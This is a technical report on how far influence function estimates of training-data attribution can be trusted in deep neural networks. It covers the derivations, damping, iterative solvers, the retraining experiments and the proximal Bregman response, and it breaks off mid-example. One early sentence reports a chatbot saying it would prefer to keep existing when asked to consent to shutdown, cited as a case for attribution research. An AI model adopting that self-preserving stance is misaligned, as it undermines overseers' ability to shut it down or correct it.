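# How far influence function estimates can be trusted in deep neural networks

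## What an influence function estimates and what it assumes

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one of its training examples counted for slightly more or less, without retraining the model. Statisticians developed the method in the 1970s for small models such as linear regressions. Since 2017, machine-learning researchers have applied it to neural networks as a form of training data attribution, which scores training examples by how much they contributed to a model's behaviour. The derivation assumes conditions that deep networks do not meet, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

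A model's output alone is weak evidence of how the model produced it. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) examined a chatbot's response to a request that it consent to being shut down. The chatbot replied that it would prefer to continue existing. It might have been splicing together passages from its training text or drawing on something more general, and the reply is consistent with both explanations. Knowing which training texts made the model more likely to give that reply would help to decide between them.

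Attribution can also expose faults in the data. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) trained a simple classifier on the records of 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. They had removed 20 of the 24 children from the data, and three of the four who remained were returning patients. The model misclassified many children in the test set. Its coefficients did little to reveal the cause, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one indicating a child. But when Koh and Liang computed influence scores for one misclassified child, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential example.

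The direct way to learn what a training example contributed is leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting the example, training again and measuring what changed. Doing this for every example in a dataset of n examples takes n training runs. That is feasible for a regression on a few dozen points but impractical for a network when a single run already takes a lot of compute.

### The classical formula

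Training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss over the n training examples:

J(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ)

Here zᵢ is a training example and L(zᵢ, θ) measures how badly the model with weights θ does on it. Now give one example, z, a small extra weight ε, and let θ(ε) stand for the weights that minimise the new objective:

J(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

The curve θ(ε) is the response function. At ε = 0 it gives the trained model. At ε = 1/n it gives the model trained with a second copy of z, and at ε = −1/n it gives the model trained without z, because the extra term cancels z's own term in the average. Computing the whole curve would require retraining at every value of ε. The influence function uses only the slope at ε = 0, which can be computed from the trained model and its data alone.

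To find that slope, start from the fact that the gradient of an objective is zero at its minimum:

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J at the trained weights. It describes the curvature of the loss, or how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. If H is invertible, a standard result of calculus called the implicit function theorem guarantees that, close to the trained weights and for small ε, the solutions of this equation form a single smooth curve. One may therefore differentiate the equation with respect to ε. At ε = 0 the term that carries a factor ε drops out, leaving

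H θ′(0) + ∇L(z, θ(0)) = 0

and so

θ′(0) = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ(0))

This is the influence of z on the weights. The negative gradient is the direction in which z pulls the weights. The inverse Hessian rescales that pull, so the weights move little in directions where the training loss is steeply curved and a long way in directions where it is nearly flat. Koh and Liang describe this as the resistance of the other training points.

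Weights are hard to interpret, so researchers usually want the effect on something measurable, such as the loss on a test example t. The chain rule supplies it:

influence of z on the loss at t = −∇L(t, θ(0))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ(0))

Throughout this report, ε is weight added to z. A positive influence on a quantity means that more weight on z raises it, so an example with positive influence on a test loss harms that prediction, and one with negative influence helps it. Multiplying the influence by −1/n estimates the effect of removing z. Some papers, including *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022), define ε as weight removed, so their version of the formula has no minus sign.

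### A case small enough to check by hand

For example, a model with a single parameter θ can be fitted to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, with loss ½(x − θ)² on each number x. The average loss is lowest at the mean, θ = 4. There, the gradient of the loss on 10 is 4 − 10 = −6 and the Hessian is 1, so the influence of 10 on θ is 6. Removing 10 means setting ε = −1/4, so the estimated change in θ is 6 × (−1/4) = −1.5. This gives an estimate of 2.5 for the new mean, but the actual mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

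The problem is convex with a single minimum, and the arithmetic is exact, so the whole discrepancy is linearization error, which comes from replacing a curve with a straight line. The true response function is (4 + 10ε)/(1 + ε), and the influence estimate follows its tangent at ε = 0, which is 4 + 6ε.

The chain rule adds a second linear approximation, this time of the test loss as a function of θ. Suppose the test example is the number 5. Its loss is 0.5 when θ is 4, and the influence of the training example 10 on that loss is −6, so 10 is a helpful example. The formula predicts that removing it will raise the loss by 1.5. The loss actually rises by 4, because it grows with the square of the distance between θ and 5.

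Statisticians had an exact correction to the influence estimate for linear regression forty years before anyone tried the formula on a neural network. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, used what is essentially the first derivative of an estimator to study how robust the estimator is to small changes near an assumed model. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, asked which single data point a fitted regression depended on most. In sixteen years of American employment figures, 1956 fitted the regression worst, but deleting 1951 changed the fit most. Cook did not need to refit the regression for each deletion, because the exact change equals the influence estimate divided by 1 − v, where v is the point's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how unusual its inputs are. Each of the four numbers above has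 a leverage of 1/4, so dividing the estimate of −1.5 by 3/4 gives the exact change, −2.

With a million numbers instead of four, v would be one millionth and the correction would not matter. But the leverages in a regression add up to the number of parameters, so they are small on average only when the examples far outnumber the parameters. Deep networks often have more parameters than examples.

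### How deep networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that the loss has a unique minimum with positive curvature, that the model has been trained all the way to that minimum, and that the change in the data is small enough for its effect to be approximately linear.

When the loss is strictly convex, retraining reaches the same minimum from any starting weights. A network with more weights than training examples typically has many settings of those weights that fit the data equally well, and which one training reaches depends on where it started. Removing an example therefore doesn't determine a single retrained model. An experimenter can retrain without the example from the original starting weights (a cold start) or continue training without it from the trained weights (a warm start). In a network, the two can end at very different weights. The influence function is a slope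 at the trained weights, so it corresponds more naturally to the warm start. But someone who asks what the model would have been like if it had never seen the example is asking about the cold start.

Developers also stop training before the minimum, to save computation or to avoid overfitting. The gradient of J is then not zero, so the first equation of the derivation fails. Stopping early also complicates the comparison with retraining. Bae and colleagues point out that when an experimenter removes an example and continues training, much of the change in the weights may come from the additional training. Koh and Liang partly defend the method by arguing that, close to a minimum, the step that retraining would take is the sum of one part that is the same whichever example is removed and another part proportional to the influence. Incomplete training should therefore not change the ranking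 of examples, provided the weights are close to a minimum.

The formula also requires inverting the Hessian, which means dividing by each of its eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue is the curvature along one direction in the space of weights. If an eigenvalue is zero, the inverse does not exist, and if one is tiny, the estimate can become very large. If one is negative, the formula moves the weights the wrong way along that direction. All of these can occur in a network that is not at a strict minimum.

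The requirement that the change be small seems the most likely of the four to hold when we remove one example from a large dataset, and less likely to hold when we remove a tenth of the data. Even for a single example, it isn't guaranteed to hold. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, warn that the curvature of very deep networks may be so large that the linear approximation is poor.

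The formula also assumes that the loss has two derivatives everywhere. Many networks use activation functions with a kink, where the second derivative does not exist. Koh and Liang tested this on a simpler model, a linear classifier whose loss has such a kink, and found that the formula considerably overestimated the effect of removing examples. When they used a slightly rounded loss in the influence calculation, without changing the trained model, the predicted effects closely matched those measured by retraining.

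### Damping, the Gauss–Newton Hessian and iterative solvers

The usual remedy for near-zero or negative curvature is damping, which adds a small positive number λ to every eigenvalue of H before inverting, so that H becomes H + λI. With λ = 0.01, a direction of curvature 1 is almost unaffected, while a direction of curvature 0.0001 is multiplied by about 99 instead of 10,000. If some eigenvalues are negative, λ has to be larger than the absolute value of the most negative one.

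Damping stabilises the arithmetic, but it also changes what is being estimated. Bae and colleagues show that it is equivalent to adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ(0)‖² to the retraining objective. This penalty holds the new weights near the old ones, and a larger λ holds them closer. In the four-number example, λ = 1 would halve the influence of 10 and put the estimated mean after its removal at 3.25 instead of 2.5.

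A second repair replaces the Hessian itself. The curvature of a network's loss has two sources: the loss curves as a function of the network's outputs, and the outputs curve as a function of the weights. The Gauss–Newton Hessian keeps the first and drops the second, which amounts to treating the outputs as linear in the weights. In symbols it is the average over training examples of

Jᵀ K J

where J now stands for the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, and K for the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. When the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are, this matrix never has a negative eigenvalue, and any positive λ makes it invertible. Most recent work on networks uses the damped Gauss–Newton version. According to Bae and colleagues, what it approximates is a modified retraining problem, the proximal Bregman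 response function (PBRF), and not leave-one-out retraining.

The remaining obstacle is the Hessian's size. Its number of entries is the square of the number of weights, which comes to about 7 million for a network with 2,616 weights and about 2.7 × 10²¹ for a language model with 52 billion. The second matrix is too large to store, let alone invert. But the formula only uses the inverse multiplied by a gradient, which is called the inverse-Hessian-vector product. This product has to be computed only once for each query, the output whose training sources one is looking for. Its dot product with each training example's gradient then gives that example's score, whereas retraining would require a separate run for each example.

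Iterative solvers find the product without ever writing the matrix down. They rely on the fact that multiplying a Hessian by a vector costs about as much as computing a gradient. The method of conjugate gradients treats the problem as the minimisation of a quadratic function, but each of its steps passes through the whole dataset. LiSSA, short for Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm, works from small random batches instead. Write G for the Gauss–Newton Hessian and v for the gradient. LiSSA starts with r = v and repeatedly replaces r with

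v + r − α(G + λI) r

where α is a small scaling constant. Once r stops changing, α(G + λI) r must equal v, so α times r is the product sought.

The iteration converges slowly in directions where the damped curvature c is small, because each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − αc. If αc is 0.001, a step removes a thousandth of the error, and thousands of steps are needed. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) derive an error bound with the same geometric decay in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*. Sampling the batches at random also adds noise. Stopping early underestimates the flattest directions, which has much the same effect as more damping. For their 52-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues replaced iteration with EK-FAC, a layer-by-layer approximation to the curvature.

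### The 2017 test on a small network

Researchers who check influence estimates against retraining usually report a correlation. Pearson correlation measures how closely the predicted and actual changes fall along a straight line, while Spearman correlation compares only their rank order. Basu and colleagues think Spearman is often the better choice because most users want to know which examples matter most.

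Neither measure detects an error of scale. In the four-number example, with 5 as the test case, the predicted changes in loss from removing 1, 2, 3 and 10 are −0.75, −0.5, −0.25 and 1.5. The actual changes are −0.5, −0.44, −0.28 and 4. The Spearman correlation is 1 and the Pearson correlation is 0.99, although the actual effect of removing 10, the most important example, is more than two and a half times the estimate. That one extreme point is also enough to produce most of the Pearson correlation.

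Koh and Liang brought influence functions into deep learning with comparisons of this kind on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They began with logistic regression, a convex model, using 55,000 images and 7,840 parameters. For a test image the model misclassified, they took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. LiSSA did about as well as an exact solution.

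Their test on a deep network was harder and much smaller. They trained a convolutional network, the standard design for images, with 2,616 parameters on a tenth of the dataset. It had still not converged after 500,000 steps, since another 500,000 lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. The Hessian was not positive definite, so they added damping of 0.01. They then removed each of the 100 most influential training images in turn, retraining for 30,000 steps each time. The Pearson correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86.

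The method succeeded there even though two of its assumptions were violated, and this encouraged others to use it on networks. But the conditions were favourable. Retraining began from a warm start, where a local estimate is most likely to be accurate. The comparison was also restricted to the examples with the largest estimated influence. This probably helped, because getting the signs right is enough to produce a high correlation among strongly helpful and strongly harmful examples. The network was tiny even for 2017, since retraining a larger one a hundred times would have taken too much compute. Basu and colleagues, reviewing the evidence three years later, knew of few other deep networks on which anyone had shown the estimates to work.

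## Comparisons with retraining after one example is removed

Basu and colleagues tested how far Koh and Liang's 2017 success extended and concluded that influence estimates in deep learning are fragile. Like Koh and Liang, they removed the training examples with the highest estimates one at a time and retrained briefly from a warm start after each removal. They used the measured changes in the test example's loss as the ground truth for the estimates.

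### The Iris experiments

Basu and colleagues began with a network small enough that they could compute and invert its Hessian exactly. They trained it on Iris, a dataset with four measurements of each of 150 flowers from three species. The basic network had one hidden layer of five units. They trained it for 60,000 steps and retrained for 7,500, using all the training data at every step. Their test example was the flower with the highest loss. They scored the estimates on the 16.6% of training flowers that ranked highest, at most 25 flowers.

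Influence estimates matched retraining much better when the network was trained with weight decay, which adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights to the training loss and so raises the curvature in every direction. The Spearman correlation between estimates and retraining was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.508 without it. Without weight decay, the Hessian was singular and needed damping of 0.001, and the estimates of how far the weights would move were also much less accurate.

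Influence estimates were less accurate for larger networks. As the hidden layer grew from 8 units to 50, their correlation with the retraining results fell from 0.82 to 0.56. The correlation also fell considerably as depth increased, up to eight layers. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rose with depth, and the paper attributes part of the decline to this sharper curvature. Raising weight decay from 0.03 to 0.075 flattened the loss and increased one correlation from 0.47 to 0.72. Estimates computed with LiSSA were only slightly less accurate than those from exact inversion of the Hessian.

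Every training step used all the data, so the retrainings differed only in which flower was missing. Noise in the ground truth is therefore unlikely to explain the poor results on Iris. However, each correlation used 25 flowers or fewer, so chance alone could produce a drop from 0.82 to 0.56, although Basu and colleagues describe a consistent decline over the widths in between.

### Larger networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10

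They next returned to the small convolutional network of 2017 and a tenth of MNIST, this time with several high-loss test images. With weight decay, the Spearman correlation for the 100 most influential training images ranged from 0.38 to 0.92, depending on the test image. Agreement was much weaker for 100 training images from the 30th percentile of influence. Without weight decay, it was poor for both sets.

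The main comparison covered six architectures on the full MNIST dataset and five of them on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. LeNet is an early convolutional network, with 44,000 parameters here. VGG and ResNet are much larger, and the numbers in their names are their layer counts. For each network, Basu and colleagues chose the test image with the highest loss and one with the median loss. They removed the 40 most influential training images one at a time, retraining after each removal for 6% of the original number of steps. The table gives the Pearson correlations between the influence estimates and the retraining results.

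| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | MNIST, highest loss, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.41 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| VGG13 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| VGG14 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
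| ResNet18 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| ResNet50 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

On MNIST, the correlation for the highest-loss image fell from 0.95 in the small network to 0.24 in ResNet50. Basu and colleagues read this as an effect of depth, but the correlations are too imprecise to show more than a difference between the two small networks and the four large ones. If estimates and true effects were unrelated, a sample of 40 examples would still give a correlation of at least 0.31 in either direction about one time in twenty. The ResNet50 result is therefore compatible with no relationship, and the differences among the four large networks could be chance. The gap between the small and large networks is too big to be chance, but LeNet's correlation also dropped from 0.83 to 0.28 when the test image changed.

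The CIFAR-10 results do not fit the pattern. VGG13 had a correlation of 0.34 on MNIST but 0.67 on CIFAR-10, the harder dataset. Removing weight decay, which had ruined the estimates on Iris, improved them for VGG13, VGG14 and ResNet18. Basu and colleagues suggested that networks of a given size have less spare capacity on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, and that each architecture may need its own setting of weight decay, but they said the precise reasons were hard to establish. Their first suggestion is hard to reconcile with their CIFAR-100 result. CIFAR-100 has as many images as CIFAR-10 and ten times as many classes, so it should leave a network even less spare capacity, yet ResNet18's Pearson correlation there was only 0.15 when they pooled several test images.

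### Noise in the ImageNet ground truth

The largest test used ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs. Basu and colleagues trained a ResNet50 with about 25.5 million parameters and picked two test images at random, a kit fox and a gila monster. For each test image, they retrained the network without each of the 50 most influential training images in turn. Each retraining lasted two epochs (passes through the data), or about 5% of the original training time. The correlations between the influence estimates and the retraining results were all below 0.15.

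They doubted their own ground truth, though, because the measured changes varied a lot. To see the effect of the extra training alone, they trained the original model for two more epochs on all the data. Overall accuracy rose only from 92.302% to 92.336%, but the loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. The image whose loss fell must have been the kit fox, which started at 2.634, because the gila monster started at only 0.081 and a loss cannot go below zero. The kit fox's loss therefore fell by about a quarter even though no example had been removed.

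A shift of 0.679 would not matter if it were the same in all 50 retrainings, because adding a constant to every measured change leaves both kinds of correlation the same. Koh and Liang could therefore argue that incomplete training need not change the ranking of examples. But a network on ImageNet learns from small batches in random order. Unless the experimenter fixes that order, the extra training will change the loss by a different amount each time. If those amounts varied by only 1% of 0.679, or about 0.007, removing one photograph out of 1.2 million would have to change the loss by more than that for its effect to be detectable.

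Noise of this kind limits the correlation that any estimate can reach. If the random differences between retrainings are ten times as large as the differences between the true effects of the removed images, even a perfect estimate would reach a correlation of only about 0.1. The ImageNet result is therefore weak evidence about whether the estimates were right. Basu and colleagues suggested removing groups of examples instead, so that the effect would be large enough to measure.

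### The repeated Iris runs

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, returned to the Iris dataset to test how much the results depended on the random starting weights. Basu and colleagues had checked this for two small networks on MNIST and found that the correlations varied little, but they reported no statistical test of the effects of width and depth. Epifano and colleagues ran each configuration 50 times, varying either the width of a network with one hidden layer or the depth of a network with five units per layer. They found no significant effect of either on the Spearman correlation. They also found that regularization improved the estimates, as the earlier study had.

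On larger networks, with ten runs each, they saw much the same decline as Basu and colleagues. The correlation was significant only for a small, fully connected network on MNIST and fell sharply as the number of parameters grew. The two studies agree that the usual test gives poor results on larger models, though they disagree about the effects of width and depth on a dataset of 150 flowers.

Even the disagreement about Iris may be smaller than it looks. Epifano and colleagues computed influence for only the last layer, and on Iris they also retrained only that layer. As Koh and Liang point out, training the top layer of an otherwise frozen network amounts to fitting a logistic regression to the features below it, which is a convex problem regardless of depth. Adding layers changes the features but does not introduce the many minima and irregular curvature that Basu and colleagues blamed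 for the failures. The two groups also removed different flowers, since Epifano and colleagues chose the 40 with the highest training loss, regardless of influence. Their paper's text gives p > 0.5 for width and depth while a figure caption gives p > .05, and the two also contradict each other on whether the largest eigenvalue grew with network size.

Epifano and colleagues concluded that the validation procedure itself may make influence estimates appear fragile. One of their two objections was to the Spearman correlation, which was about 0.85 both in a case on Iris where the estimated and actual changes had a similar pattern and in one on MNIST where they differed widely. This is a fair warning about relying on ranks, but a measure that ignores errors of scale can only make the estimates look better, so it cannot explain why correlations are low.

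Their other complaint, about retraining, is more serious. They tracked the test loss during retraining and found that it settled smoothly on Iris but fluctuated on MNIST. They took the fluctuations as a sign that the model had left the minimum where it started. If so, the retrained model is no longer the kind of nearby solution that the formula describes. They added that nobody had shown for large datasets that continuing from trained weights gives the same answer as retraining from scratch. Basu and colleagues had compared the two and found similar correlations, but a comparison on small models does not show whether the same holds for large ones.

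Epifano and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell exactly where or why the procedure fails. They also argued that, because the validation was flawed, there was no evidence that influence function explanations are inaccurate. By the same reasoning, there is also no evidence that they are accurate, at least for large networks.

### Depth, width and weight decay

Bae and colleagues studied the same factors in fully connected networks trained on a tenth of MNIST. They found no strong relation between depth and the mismatch with retraining. Linearization error fell as the network grew wider, and weight decay reduced every component of the mismatch. Because they measured distances between network outputs, their results are not directly comparable with correlations. Still, the results do not support the idea that depth or width in itself makes influence estimates less accurate.

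Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime*, explain the role of weight decay theoretically for networks with one very wide hidden layer. As the width grows, such a network behaves increasingly like kernel regression, a convex method whose predictions depend on fixed similarities between examples. This makes it possible to calculate the effect of deleting an example and compare it with the classical influence formula.

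The formula uses the trained model's error on the training example z. The true effect depends, to a good approximation, on a different error, the one that a model trained without z would make on z. With little regularization, a very wide network fits its training examples almost perfectly. Its error on z is then close to zero, so the formula predicts that removing z will hardly matter, even if the model would get z badly wrong without having seen it. Zhang and Zhang show that, apart from a small second-order term, the relative error of the estimate is at least

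m / (m + λ)

where m is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of similarities between training examples, and λ is the strength of a penalty that holds the weights near their starting values. If m is 1 and λ is 0.01, the formula misses at least 99% of the true effect. If λ is 10, the bound is only 9%. Cook's correction solves the same problem in linear regression, where such an example has a leverage close to 1. Leverage differs from one example to the next, so the ranking can suffer as well as the scale.

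Zhang and Zhang also proposed an estimate based on the kernel itself and tested it by retraining without each of the 40 most influential images. On CIFAR-10, the Spearman correlation rose from 0.86 to 0.96 as the hidden layer grew from 10,000 units to 80,000. So with a suitable method, the effect of removing an example can be easier to predict in a wider network. However, their networks had only one hidden layer and were hundreds of times wider than those used on Iris.

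Weight decay is the best supported of the three factors, since theory and several experiments both indicate that some of it helps. But the CIFAR-10 results show that it does not always help, and on small MNIST, Basu and colleagues saw the correlations decline once the weight-decay factor passed 0.01. The evidence that depth makes the estimates worse is weaker, because it comes mostly from comparisons between architectures that differ in many other ways, with only two test images for each.

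### What a few dozen chosen removals can show

Choosing training examples for their high estimates affects the correlation in several ways that are hard to separate. It can raise the correlation because the effects of these examples are more likely to exceed the noise. It can also lower it if large errors in the estimates put some examples in the top 40, or if all 40 have similar scores, which leaves little variation to correlate.

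The choice also hides any training example with a large true effect and a small estimate, because it never makes the list and nobody retrains without it. A high correlation among the top 40 shows that the ranking within the list is good, but not that the list contains the examples that mattered most. The poor results at the 30th percentile are a reason for concern, but they are ambiguous because those examples had similar scores and probably small true effects, which noise could easily hide.

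Testing each architecture on only one or two images is a separate weakness. Correlations on small MNIST varied widely between test images, so a difference between two architectures may reflect the images more than the architectures. The highest-loss image may also differ between networks.

### Designs that separate removal from further training

Later researchers mostly accept the criticism of the ground truth. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) notes that the measurements by Koh and Liang and by Basu and colleagues may reflect extra training steps instead of the missing example. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) lists randomness in initialisation and training among the main sources of error in single-example tests. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes the effect of removing one example as highly sensitive to randomness in retraining.

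In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to remove the effect of longer training from the comparison. They train further from the final weights twice, once on all the data and once without the example, and take the difference between the two outcomes. They then average this difference over different random orders of the data. The result measures how sensitive the finished model is to an example, which is narrower than measuring how much the example contributed during the original training.

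Wei and colleagues tested eight attribution methods against this standard on tabular, image and text data. The simplest methods take the dot product of the training and test gradients and leave out the Hessian. These sometimes matched the standard well at first, but the match weakened as the further training continued. Influence functions were steadier, but they never matched the standard as well as the simple methods did at their best. Influence estimates remained imperfect even after the researchers corrected for longer training and averaged over the order of the data, so a flawed ground truth cannot fully explain the disappointing results.

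Averaging can also reveal effects that are hard to see in a single run. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports an experiment with a small network trained on data about concrete. The researchers made predictions by unrolled differentiation, which follows an example's effect through the training steps. The correlation between these predictions and individual retrained models was close to zero, because the outcomes varied widely from run to run and hardly depended on which example was removed. A clear correlation appeared when the researchers compared averages over many random seeds. This shows that removing one example has a measurable average effect, but it does not show that influence functions predict it.

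*LoRIF* (2026) comes closer to a modern version of the test that Basu and colleagues ran. The experiment used GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and 1,024 passages from Wikipedia. The researchers randomly chose 50 passages to remove before computing any influence scores, so the selection did not favor passages with high estimates. For each of 50 random seeds, they trained one model on all the passages and 50 models that each left out one of the chosen passages, 2,550 runs in total. Within a seed, all the models had the same starting weights and saw the data in the same order. They then averaged over the seeds and compared the measured effects with the estimates on 487 test passages.

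The mean Spearman correlation was 0.36 for one version of the influence estimate and 0.40 for another. The 95% intervals extend about 0.01 either side, but they account only for the choice of test passages, not the choice of the 50 removed passages. Both versions compress the gradients to save storage, and averaging over 50 seeds leaves some noise, so the influence formula itself may be somewhat more accurate than these correlations indicate. However, the small dataset made the task easier, because one passage in 1,024 carries more than a thousand times the weight of one photograph in ImageNet. Even with this dataset, measuring the effects of 50 passages took 2,550 training runs.

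## The proximal Bregman response: what the estimates approximate in a neural network

The experiments so far treated retraining as the correct result and measured the estimates' error against it. Bae and colleagues instead started with the damped Gauss–Newton estimate, as researchers actually compute it for networks, and looked for a training problem whose solution it approximates. That solution is the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. They concluded that influence functions in networks are not necessarily fragile, because the estimates accurately approximate the PBRF rather than the result of retraining, which researchers thought they were estimating.

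*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) as a classical way to formulate influence functions without unrealistic assumptions. But according to *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences* (2026), there is still no universal consensus on how to interpret influence functions in neural networks.

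### From retraining to the estimate in five steps

Bae and colleagues go from leave-one-out retraining to the computed estimate one change at a time. They compare the results before and after each change to measure each source of mismatch separately.

The warm-start gap is the difference between the results of training without the example z from a cold start and from a warm start. It arises when the loss has many minima. If such a loss is quadratic, for instance, gradient descent goes to the minimum closest to its starting point, so the two starts can lead to different minima.

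Next they add the penalty on moving away from the trained weights that damping implies. The resulting difference is the proximity gap. On a quadratic loss, stopping gradient descent early has much the same effect as this penalty, so the penalised solution resembles the model after a limited amount of further training. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* sets the corresponding damping strength λ to 1 divided by the product of the learning rate and the number of steps.

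The non-convergence gap arises because further training changes a model that has not reached a minimum. Bae and colleagues illustrate this with a partly trained classifier that separates points in a plane. When they delete one point, the influence estimate shifts the boundary only near that point. Retraining shifts it everywhere, because it also improves the model's fit to the other points. To exclude this effect, they replace the training loss with an objective that the trained weights already minimise, and define the PBRF as the solution to that objective after the point is deleted.

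Two approximations remain. The influence formula treats the network's outputs as linear in the weights, the training losses as quadratic in the outputs, and the loss on z as linear. The resulting linearization error grows with the size of the change to the data. Methods such as LiSSA also only approximate the inverse-Hessian-vector product, which adds solver error.

Bae and colleagues call the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence differences "gaps" because each is a difference between the exact solutions of two well-defined problems. Someone could reasonably want either solution, so a gap is not a miscalculation. Linearization error and solver error, by contrast, are differences between a computed number and the exact solution it is supposed to approximate. In the networks Bae and colleagues tested, the three gaps made up most of the mismatch.

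If that is right, a poor correlation with retraining is little evidence of how good the calculation is. But the choice of words doesn't determine what the estimates are useful for. All five differences are errors for someone who needs to know the result of retraining from a cold start.

### The proximal Bregman objective

Let θˢ stand for the weights at which training stopped, whether or not they are a minimum. Let yᵢˢ be the trained network's output on example i, and let ℓᵢ(y) be the loss on that example if the output were y. For a given extra weight ε on z, the PBRF is the set of weights θ that minimises

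(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(f(θ, xᵢ), yᵢˢ) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

where f(θ, xᵢ) is the network's output on input xᵢ, and D is a measure of distance between outputs.

The middle term represents the change in the data. Removing z means setting ε to −1/n, so minimising this term increases the loss on z. The term containing D penalises changes in the model's predictions on the training examples, and the last term penalises changes in its weights. The solution is therefore a nearby model that does worse on z but predicts much the same as before on the rest of the training data.

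The distance D is a Bregman divergence:

Dᵢ(y, yᵢˢ) = ℓᵢ(y) − ℓᵢ(yᵢˢ) − ∇ℓᵢ(yᵢˢ)ᵀ(y − yᵢˢ)

The last two terms describe the tangent to the loss at the current output, so D is the height of the loss above its tangent. A convex curve never falls below its tangent, so D is never negative, and it is zero when y equals yᵢˢ.

For example, suppose the loss is ½(y − 1)² and the trained model outputs 0.8. The loss has a slope of −0.2 there, so ordinary training would push the output up towards 1. Subtracting the tangent leaves ½(y − 0.8)², which is smallest at the current output and no longer depends on the true target, 1. The same happens with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. If the trained network gives an image a 70% chance of being a 3 and a 30% chance of being an 8, those probabilities replace the true label as the target. Bae and colleagues describe the term as the training error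 on a dataset with the model's own predictions as labels.

When ε is zero, θˢ is therefore the only optimum, however early training stopped. Every divergence and the penalty on the weights are zero at θˢ. Any other weights incur a positive penalty, and no divergence can be negative to offset it. This argument requires the loss to be convex in the network's outputs, but not in its weights.

The same construction works for other kinds of change to the data. *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that pass information along the edges of a graph, and predicts the effect of adding or deleting an edge. It keeps both penalties and replaces the middle term with the difference between the loss on the original graph and the loss on the edited one. The solution is then a set of weights near θˢ that does badly on the original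 graph and well on the edited one.

### Deriving the damped Gauss–Newton formula

The derivation follows the same steps as the classical one. Let θ(ε) be the minimum of the proximal Bregman objective for a given ε. The gradient of the objective is zero there:

(1/n) Σᵢ Jᵢᵀ [∇ℓᵢ(f(θ(ε), xᵢ)) − ∇ℓᵢ(yᵢˢ)] + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) + λ(θ(ε) − θˢ) = 0

Jᵢ is the matrix of derivatives of the network's output on example i with respect to the weights. The bracketed term is the slope of the loss at the new output minus its slope at the old output.

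Now differentiate with respect to ε and set ε to zero. The product rule gives two pieces for each example in the sum. One comes from the change in Jᵢ, and it is multiplied by the bracket, which is zero at θˢ. The other comes from the change in the bracket, whose rate of change is KᵢJᵢθ′(0), where Kᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the output. Only this second piece survives, and the sum becomes Gθ′(0), with

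G = (1/n) Σᵢ JᵢᵀKᵢJᵢ

This is the Gauss–Newton Hessian. The whole equation reduces to

(G + λI) θ′(0) + ∇L(z, θˢ) = 0

and so

θ′(0) = −(G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θˢ)

Taking the dot product with the gradient of a query's loss gives the influence on that query, as before.

In the classical derivation, the Gauss–Newton matrix is an approximation because it omits the curvature of the network's outputs. For the proximal Bregman response it is exact, because that curvature is multiplied by a bracketed term that equals zero. *Steering by Influence* (2026) therefore describes the formula as the exact influence for a different object. The formula is exact only for the slope at ε = 0, so estimating the effect of removing a whole example still means extrapolating in a straight line from ε = 0 to ε = −1/n.

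The derivation doesn't require a convex training loss or a fully trained model. But it guarantees a single smooth solution curve only for small ε, and in a deep network the objective may have several minima by the time ε reaches −1/n. Bae and colleagues found the PBRF numerically by starting from the trained weights and minimising the new objective for half as many epochs as the original training. Other derivations lead to influence functions without the Bregman objective, including one from unrolled differentiation in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*.

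### A worked example with two weights

A model with two weights is enough to show how far these definitions can diverge. It predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has ten training examples, five with input (1, 0) and five with input (0, 1). Every target is 1 and the loss is half the squared error. The prediction for (1, 0) is w₁ and the prediction for (0, 1) is w₂, so the average loss is

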